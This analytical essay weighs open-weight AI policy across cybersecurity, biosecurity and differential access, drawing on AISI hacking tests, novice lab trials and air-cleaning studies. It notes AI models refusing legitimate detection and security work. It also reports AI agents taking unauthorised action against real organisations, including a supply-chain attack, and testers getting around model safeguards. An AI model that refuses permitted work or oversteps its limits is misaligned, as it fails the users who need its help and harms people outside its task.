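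The best evidence against Yudkowsky comes from cybersecurity in 2026. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who according to Fasano and colleagues found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model had similar skills. Finding a vulnerability does not repair it, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, but the defenders started before the open model arrived. They had strong reasons to, since companies lose money when criminals break into their software and a repair is cheap to copy. Yudkowsky's objection is more convincing for protections such as cleaner air, which no single customer has enough reason to buy.

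Toner acknowledged that her strategy might not work. A new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Very fast progress could also bring several new threats at once, along with economic disruption and international crises, and she wrote that she did not like humanity's chances in that case. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each defense took 24 months to build, defenders would always have four large projects under way, even if they started each on time.

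She also excluded AI takeover from the argument. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. A long lag between the frontier and open models may even increase the risk of takeover. Kokotajlo wanted several companies within three months of the frontier, and Buterin's balance of power depends on rivals staying close to the leader. The best open model met Kokotajlo's standard when its weights came out in November 2026, but would fall far short if developers delayed each release by another year to give defenders time.

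## In cybersecurity, do attackers or defenders gain more from the spread of AI?

A short lag between closed and open models would matter much less if open models helped defenders more than attackers. Buterin expects this to be true in the "endgame" of cybersecurity, but he admitted in *My response to AI 2027* that very smart people in the field are mostly less optimistic. He says the common view is that the best people can do is fix bugs quickly and deter attackers by stockpiling undisclosed bugs of their own.

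### Buterin's endgame

Developers already run automatic checks on each new version of a program before they release it. Buterin expects AI agents to join these checks, hunting for bugs or formally verifying the code, which means proving mathematically that it does what its designers specified. If such agents are openly available, developers can use them before release to find and fix the bugs an attacker's AI would have found. The danger, in his view, is a period when only attackers have such agents.

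He also pointed to progress in sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another, and in shrinking the part of a system that the rest depends on for security. A flaw in a phone game then does not expose the owner's bank account.

Buterin allowed two exceptions. The first is for flaws that arise because human intentions are complicated. For example, a bank's program may correctly pay whoever enters the right password, although the bank only meant to pay the account's owner. The second is for software that is not critical to security, where he expects developers to use AI to write more code instead of safer code. He thought neither exception applied to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". However, the first may apply there too, because the software that runs a water pump has to accept instructions from some people and not others, and a thief with an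 engineer's password would look authorized.

Buterin's numerical evidence is thin. He showed a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by GPT Deep Research, an AI tool. The trend depends on top-quality security techniques, which many organisations do not use. The total number of bugs can also rise while the rate falls. A program of one million lines with one bug per thousand lines has 1,000 bugs. If the rate halves but the program grows to three million lines, it has 1,500.

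His stronger argument is against *AI 2027*. If a hundred million superintelligent AIs could not write code without such flaws, he argued, then superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. That is a good reply to Kokotajlo, but it does not help a hospital facing criminals and the AI of 2026.

### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. They assumed that a system contains a fixed number of flaws, that each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other, and that twice the effort finds twice as many until none are left. The result is a short formula:

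expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

Suppose a system has 10 flaws. If each side finds two, the defender misses 80 percent of the flaws, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days. If better tools let each side find five, the attacker can expect 2.5. But if each side finds eight, the number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all 10, it falls to zero.

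At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender does not know about. But the number of flaws is finite, and a defender who searches hard enough eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe compared this to building a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall.

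Buterin's two cases are the extremes of this model. The attacker has eight zero days if it finds all 10 flaws while the defender still finds two, and none if both find everything. In the period between these extremes, a tool that both sides share equally can still leave the defender worse off.

The model also supports Buterin's hopes for smaller trusted systems. When both sides search equally hard, the attacker's expected number of zero days is at most a quarter of the number of flaws, or 2.5 for a system with 10 flaws and one for a system with four. The defender needs less effort to find all the flaws in the system with four.

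Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated bug-finding "ambiguous", because attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often with automated tools than with human experts. That overlap would help defenders, since a flaw that both sides know about is not a zero day. It also suggests an argument for open models. If attackers use a public model, a developer can run the same model first and get some idea of what they will find. But the developer has to search at least as thoroughly as the attackers, who may fine-tune the model or spend more on running it.

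### Late repairs, many owners and new code

In the model, defenders fix every flaw they find. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every owner of the software has to install it. The table shows what happens to the same system of 10 flaws if defenders fix only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair half |
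|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

With half of the repairs missing, better tools help the attacker all the way, and the turn in the defender's favour never comes. (One half is only an illustration.)

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argued that many companies are in this position, calling them "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install security updates late. They cited a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing them within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

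Neglecting security used to be fairly rational, because there were more vulnerable companies than trained criminals to attack them. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $1,000 by attacking a small firm, but the attack takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. The attack would lose money however bad the firm's security is. If an AI can do most of the work for $200, the attack becomes profitable. Murphy and Stone expect many vulnerable firms to improve their security only after suffering substantial damage.

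They also noted that investigators often identify hackers from human habits, such as the way they design their tools. An attack by an AI may contain fewer of these clues, which would also weaken the threat of arrest.

A criminal who doesn't mind which company pays needs only one weak victim. If each of 100 organisations has a 2 percent chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 87 percent. An organisation can still stop an intruder if it notices in time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models many attacks against several layers of defense. In the model, a small loss of defensive speed has the same effect as a very large increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow the attacker, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or limiting how fast anyone can copy files.

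Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but they also said that defense wins decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than developers create new ones. Murphy and Stone cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though he thinks it may also help engineers design safer ones.

### How well can AI attack a simulated network?

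The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public record of tests. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's technology ministry, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of 10 attempts. It also completed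 a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of 10, which no model had done before. But these networks were undefended and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

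AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy. It simulates a research company with three separately managed networks, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and other strong protections. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier tests, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to discover. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

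AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 attempts that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported that both models designed experiments and built their own tools when they met an unfamiliar obstacle, behaviour it had not seen in earlier tests.

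The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists:

- Nobody, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.
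- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result is less alarming for a closed model than for an open one. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model with skills similar to GPT-6 Astra's could appear in the first half of 2027.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The trailing-edge companies that Murphy and Stone described are probably in more danger than the test suggests, because nobody monitors their networks, just as nobody monitored the simulated one.

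### Attacks on real organisations

In late November 2026 an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions cut off millions of people from online benefit services, many of which were still unavailable on the fifth day. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* described the attack as AI-assisted and reported that the government had not yet said who was responsible. Neither TRT Haber nor Engadget named the model the attackers used. The attack is therefore not evidence for or against open weights, because the attackers could have used an open model, a closed model whose safeguards they had bypassed, or both.

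Keeping a model closed does not completely prevent criminals from misusing it. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested, although finding a general method took several hours for a newer generation of models, up from minutes for an earlier one.

Some AI intrusions involve no malicious person. During one of AISI's tests in 2026, AI agents took prolonged, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). This was a loss of control rather than misuse, and keeping the weights closed did not prevent it.

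Most recorded attacks still begin in familiar ways. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and considered 80 of them nationally significant. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began with flaws in public-facing software, fraudulent messages, misuse of genuine accounts, or weaknesses in remote-access services. Perfect code would do little against a fraudulent message or a stolen password, so Buterin's endgame covers only part of the problem, even if his forecast about bugs is right.

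The NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged that AI was highly likely to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. This fits Murphy and Stone's argument that AI mainly removes the shortage of skilled attackers.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders have achieved a lot with AI besides finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. Developers fixed it before releasing the affected version, which is how Buterin thinks developers will work in future. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes another exercise, in which teams spent a month using frontier AI to scan the code of nine government organisations.

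The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety because AI can help find flaws much faster without getting the fixes installed any sooner. If a thousand companies use a program and 320 install a fix within two weeks, attackers can still use the flaw against the other 680.

Publishing a fix can help attackers at first, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Two-thirds of British businesses had not set themselves a deadline of two weeks or less.

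### Do defenders need models as good as the attackers'?

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in support of open weights. The letter argued that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". It acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but said open models would let many teams find and repair flaws.

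The claim about capability is sound. In the example with 10 flaws, a defender who finds two of them is in a terrible position against an attacker who finds all 10. But attackers can still gain when both sides have comparable capability. When both improve from finding two flaws to finding five, the attacker's expected zero days rise from 1.6 to 2.5. If the defender finds eight while the attacker still finds only two, they fall to 0.4. A defender is much better off with a head start than with equal capability, and a simultaneous release to everyone cannot provide a head start.

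The claim also does not show that defenders need open weights. The defenders who used Mythos Preview had one of the most capable models in the world, and it was closed. They received it before the public did, similar to the head start in the example.

Open weights help most where a closed model is unavailable or unsuitable. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may not qualify for a restricted programme or be able to afford a closed model. A hospital may be unwilling to send its code to an outside company.

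A closed model may also refuse legitimate work. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A security tester paid to break into a client's network asks many of the same questions as a criminal, and could easily be flagged by mistake. It is unclear how much work defenders lose this way. The loss would be most serious during an attack, when an engineer has no time to appeal.

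The letter also treats finding flaws and fixing them as a single activity. Mozilla, which signed it, can fix Firefox quickly with or without an open model. A small manufacturer with an unsupported control system gains almost nothing from a better bug finder, because nobody will write the fix. It needs money for a replacement, or someone to disconnect the system from the internet.

### The transition and the long run

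Attackers probably have the advantage during the transition, at least against organisations that are slow to fix their systems. AI has done more to make attacks cheaper than to get businesses to install updates faster. Zero Energy suggests that good configuration alone may not be enough, since the models it tested broke into a carefully protected network with no planted weakness. The evidence is much less clear for networks with an alert security team, because AISI has not yet published a test against one.

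For d/acc, the most useful defenses in this period are those that work before anyone has found the particular flaw. Haigh's list includes disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, taking old equipment offline if nobody can repair it, keeping tested backups and rehearsing how to recover. Haigh stressed that none of this was new advice. Any organisation can start on these measures before an open model matches GPT-6 Astra, and they also help against stolen passwords and fraudulent messages.

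In the long run, Buterin's optimism is most plausible for small, important pieces of software that someone is responsible for maintaining, such as the part of a phone that protects the user's cryptographic keys. Developers can check such code exhaustively and have a reason to keep it small. An ordinary company's network is much harder to secure because it contains programs from dozens of suppliers, some no longer maintained, and staff add new ones every year. New software can be nearly free of flaws while old software remains in use for a decade, so the transition to secure software will last as long as companies keep running the old programs.

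## In biology, can defense keep up with attack?

Defenses against disease take much longer to reach people than software fixes do, because someone has to make them and then inject, install or hand them out. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Microsoft's open letter on open weights in an Anthropic statement. He doubted that wide access to AI would help defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his example. He worried that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compared the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use.

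Amodei described this as a worry, not an established fact, and wanted developers to test models before release to settle such questions. His company also competes with open models, though he said it had never asked for a ban on them. The worry is most convincing for vaccines and drugs, which researchers cannot finish until they know the virus. It applies less to air cleaning, which people can install before anyone has identified the virus. Buterin's hopes for biology rest mainly on protections of this kind.

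### How much protection would be enough?

R0 describes how a disease spreads when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Protections lower the actual reproduction number, and an outbreak shrinks once that number is below 1. If 100 people are infected, the tenth round of infection will include about 100,000 people at a reproduction number of 2 and about 11 at 0.8.

Buterin's 18-fold reduction multiplies the effects of cleaner air (fourfold), immediate detection and isolation (threefold) and stronger immunity (1.5-fold). In *My response to AI 2027*, he put the total at "perhaps 10-20x" and thought this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. He offered these as rough figures and called his arguments speculative.

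The 18-fold figure also assumes that the protections are everywhere. Suppose instead that a share *c* of transmission would happen in places with all three protections, and the rest in places with none. The protected share falls to one-eighteenth of its former size and the rest stays the same:

new reproduction number = R0 × (1 − c + c/18) = R0 × (1 − 17c/18)

The table shows what this means for diseases that spread more or less easily.

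| R0 | Share of transmission that needs protection before the outbreak shrinks | Reproduction number if half of transmission is protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 88% | 3.2 |
| 15 | 99% | 7.9 |

This simple illustration assumes that the three protections work independently and equally well everywhere, and it ignores the immunity people gain by recovering. But it shows how quickly the requirement rises. If a third of transmission happened in homes without any protection, each case of a disease with an R0 of 3 would still infect about 1.1 people, however good the air was in every school, shop and office.

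Protection that falls short of the threshold is still much better than none. If protections blocked 85 percent of transmission, each case of a disease with an R0 of 15 would infect an average of 2.25 people instead of 15. Starting from a single case, the fifth round of infection would produce about 58 new cases instead of about 760,000. The outbreak would keep growing, but doctors and vaccine makers would have far more time to respond.

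### What have tests of cleaner air found?

In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (2025), a review of ways to clean indoor air, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues argued that air cleaning has an advantage over masks and isolation because it can run before anyone notices an outbreak. A biological weapon might spread from people who do not yet feel ill. Asking everyone to wear masks or stay apart every day as a precaution would harm schooling, work and mental health, and many people would refuse.

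Methods of clearing virus from indoor air can be compared by equivalent air changes per hour. A device provides one equivalent air change if it reduces the amount of live virus as much as supplying a roomful of virus-free air would. High-risk hospital rooms normally get 12 an hour from mechanical ventilation. Researchers who opened the windows and doors of eight hospitals measured a median of 28. In a laboratory, one air change through a high-grade filter removed 85 percent of the virus that causes Covid-19, and seven removed 99.97 percent in about 36 minutes.

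Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, might do even better. It kills microbes in the air but appears to be safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested four ceiling lamps in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages, and found much less live virus in the air. Other experiments have found effects equivalent to between 35 and 1,480 air changes an hour. Even 35 would be enough for Buterin's fourfold reduction inside a room. Added to three ordinary air changes an hour, it would cut the amount of virus in the room to roughly a thirteenth.

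Trials that count infections have been less impressive. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an older kind of ultraviolet air cleaner in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. For 110 weeks, the researchers compared areas where the devices were on with similar areas where they were off, regularly switching which areas had them on. Infections were 9 percent lower with the devices on, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers modelled the trend over the whole study, they found 12 percent fewer infections a week, which was statistically significant. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it was poorly suited to measuring a small benefit.

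If cleaner air cut transmission by only 9 percent, Buterin's whole stack would reduce transmission about fivefold instead of 18-fold. Stopping a disease with an R0 of 3 would then require protection over about 84 percent of transmission. With an R0 of 15, each case would still infect about 3 people even with protection everywhere. This is probably too pessimistic, because the devices covered only communal areas. If 12 percent of infections happened in those areas, devices that cut transmission there fourfold would produce the same 9 percent drop, so the trial cannot show whether the devices were weak or in too few rooms.

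A Danish study of far-UVC found a much larger effect, but it is less reliable. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (2026), Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues compared two care homes that had lamps with ten that did not. One of the two had lamps only in its common rooms, and the other also had them in residents' rooms. After adjustment for age, infections that needed hospital treatment were 88 percent lower in the home with fewer lamps but only 31 percent lower in the home with more, and chance could explain the smaller difference. More light should not protect people less, so other differences between the homes probably explain part of the result. For example, staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the home that did best and weekly in the other. The researchers called the findings preliminary. They did not assign homes at random, and at least one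 of them was affiliated with the company that makes the lamps.

They also found that people had unplugged a few lamps. Lerner and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem. A protection that runs every day for years has to be cheap, quiet and safe, and it must keep working after people stop worrying about pandemics. Far-UVC also sets off chemical reactions in the air that form ozone and fine particles. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small conference room. Early ozone levels in the Danish homes were too low for the monitor to detect, but Lerner and colleagues still considered long-term safety an open question. For now they recommended portable air cleaners, and ultraviolet lamps that shine only across the upper part of a room.

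Better evidence is coming slowly. Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of far-UVC in care homes. More than two years earlier, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) had described the plan for such a trial in Canada. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) sets out another ultraviolet trial, in French nursing homes. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* mentions an Italian trial in which air purifiers cut pollution in 95 classrooms by 28 percent and absence by 11 percent. Dutch researchers have studied 180 more classrooms, but *Evaluating air cleaner effectiveness in schools* (Janssen, Linde and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are still few randomised trials and little data on microbes.

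Buterin's other two factors are harder to check. The threefold reduction from detection requires people to learn within hours that they are infected and then stay home. Lerner and colleagues thought testing and air monitoring could mostly be used in advance only against known diseases, so they would miss a newly engineered one. Buterin expects to get around this with methods that read any genetic material in a sample, whereas ordinary PCR tests find only sequences their makers already know. Those methods would have to be cheap enough to run constantly in ordinary buildings. His 1.5-fold figure for immunity is also an estimate, based on a fairly crude boost to the defenses of the nose and lungs.

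### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

AI models do very well on written virology tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices did much worse than the models, which suggests that people without training often fail to ask the right question or recognise the right answer.

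*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given objectives but no instructions, and the AI models ran without their safety filters.

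Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. But people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest core task. Of those with AI, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through most tasks, even when they did not finish.

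Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 7 to 26. The trial is therefore decent evidence against an enormous effect from the models of 2025, but weak evidence about whether they had a moderate one.

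The study could easily have missed a real effect, mainly because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With the success rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do, and they warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

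*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations, makes the result less reassuring. It found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice helped hold the novices back, a repeat of the trial with newer models could turn out differently. Hong and colleagues' trial is still the best public measurement of uplift in a laboratory, but it tested models that are now well over a year old.

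### Does hands-on skill protect people?

Many biologists think the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing something repeatedly beside someone who already knows how. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately from one container to another can take a student more than 50 attempts. On this view, AI mostly makes instructions easier to find, which was never the hard part. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this view some support. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because videos show how a procedure should look.

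Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on this. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial offers some support for their argument. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on feel and judgement.

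Both sides could be right about different attackers. Lack of skill probably stops most people who act on impulse, but matters much less to someone with a biology degree or several months to practise. AI may also reduce the skill an attacker needs by making specialised biological software accessible to people with less expertise. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can take the first steps in using such software.

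In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". This means that the companies lacked evidence of safety, not that they had found an amateur who succeeded with their models' help.

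Those precautions are still in force, and they depend on the models being closed. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before OpenAI released the model in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without OpenAI's separate biology filters refused only 2 percent of requests on one dangerous task. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused all of them. The versions with the full public safeguards refused every request throughout.

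### What can open models do?

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, said in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team had found several open models "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. She also stressed that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it, and may fail at any of these steps.

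Open models' lag behind the best closed models offers less protection when the closed models are improving slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, no higher than the best models scored in the spring, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in its biological abilities. Open models a few months behind may therefore be close to the best closed ones on this test.

Open models are also useful to people who build defenses. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal comparison by a researcher and a colleague who is an expert molecular biologist. They asked several models about a laboratory method for identifying infections by reading the genetic material in patients' samples, which is similar to the detection that Buterin wants. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The expert scored answers from the open models Kimi K3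 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85 percent, and the answer from the closed Claude Opus 5 at 75 percent. This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of which model is best, but it shows how a filter meant to stop attackers can also hinder someone working on detection.

Very few developers of open models have done enough testing to know how much their models add to the risk of misuse. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in 2025 is therefore unusual.

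### Why have bioterrorists mostly failed?

The blogger Scott Alexander finds some comfort in the historical record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. Most of the agents used in past attacks, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread between people in a way that would let a small attack grow. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he thinks governments would react strongly long before anyone could destroy a town. This is part of why he prefers to wait before fighting over open weights.

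Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that no one may attempt an attack between the time AI doubles an attacker's chances and the time it multiplies them a thousandfold. The first AI-assisted attack could then be a very large one. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks both more frequent and more deadly, so that a small one comes first.

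A median is also a poor guide when a few events could do almost all the harm. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one caused a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, with 30 million deaths, the median would be zero deaths per attack, but the average would be 300,000.

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. It puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year. Multiplying 0.1 percent by 30 million deaths gives 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require a larger chance or a worse pandemic. The post calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many competent people want to commit such an attack, which nobody knows.

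In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could see this partly because Claude is closed. When people run an open model at home, its developer can't see what they do with it. Alexander's argument relies on an early warning, and open models remove one of the places where a warning might appear. A government that reacted to a first attack could ban new releases, but it could not recall the models that attackers already had.

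### Which defenses could be ready in time?

Some protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are cheap enough to start now. An attacker would probably need to buy genetic material from a company, and better screening software and proper customer checks would make that harder whichever AI the attacker had used. The same forum post estimates that strict screening could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs, though not from later models that help design new weapons. Developers could also leave virology out of an open model's training data, but someone who has the data could train it back in. In November 2026 Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise".

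Screening guards only one narrow step in an attack, and it restricts buyers rather than protecting the public directly. Guerra's team at RAND wants it to be one of four layers, along with limits on dangerous information, early detection of misuse, and a fast response that can identify who was responsible. She expects model safeguards to stop some lone attackers but not a state with a weapons programme, though the prospect of being identified might deter such a state.

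Open windows, portable air cleaners and better filters are also available now, and they are useful even if no attack comes. The 9 percent reduction in the Australian trial would mean 92 fewer respiratory infections a year for every 1,000 residents. A care home or school that would not act to prepare for a rare disaster can therefore justify the cost by what it saves in ordinary winters. But moving and heating large amounts of outdoor air is expensive in cold climates, and many modern offices have windows that do not open.

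Wide coverage is still a long way off. The Australian and Danish trials put ultraviolet devices in a total of six care homes. According to the table above, protection would have to cover 71 percent of all transmission for a disease with an R0 of 3. That would have to include many homes, where nobody can require people to run a filter.

Detecting unknown viruses and producing vaccines against them will take longest. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. AI may considerably shorten vaccine design, but it will do less to shorten the testing, manufacture and delivery of millions of doses. If all this took 24 months,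 people would be exposed for most of that time even if work began when the capability first appeared in a closed model. Amodei is probably right about this part of the defense. Over the next few years, the most realistic aim for cleaner air is to slow an outbreak enough that fewer people catch the disease before a vaccine arrives.

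## Can capability be given to defenders only?

One way to give defenders time to repair software and make vaccines is to let them use a capable AI before attackers can. Researchers call this differential access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, describe it as shaping who can use models with strong hacking skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It works only while a model is closed. Nearly all practical experience with it so far comes from cybersecurity.

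### Three levels of access

The researchers who coined the term in 2025, and who later discussed it in Lawfare, distinguish three levels. The more dangerous a model's skills are, the stricter the level should be:

- **Promote access.** The developer makes the model as easy as possible for defenders to use, for example by publishing the weights or paying for small firms to try it. This suits modest skills, especially ones that existing open models already have.
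- **Manage access.** The developer checks who its users are and decides which skills each of them can use. This suits a model that can write working exploits, which security researchers need for testing and criminals want for attacks.
- **Deny by default.** The developer admits only a few carefully vetted organisations. This suits skills close to those of a state's own hackers.

Defenders should benefit even at the strictest level. For example, a government agency could use the model to carry out test attacks on power companies' networks. The companies would learn their weaknesses without using the model.

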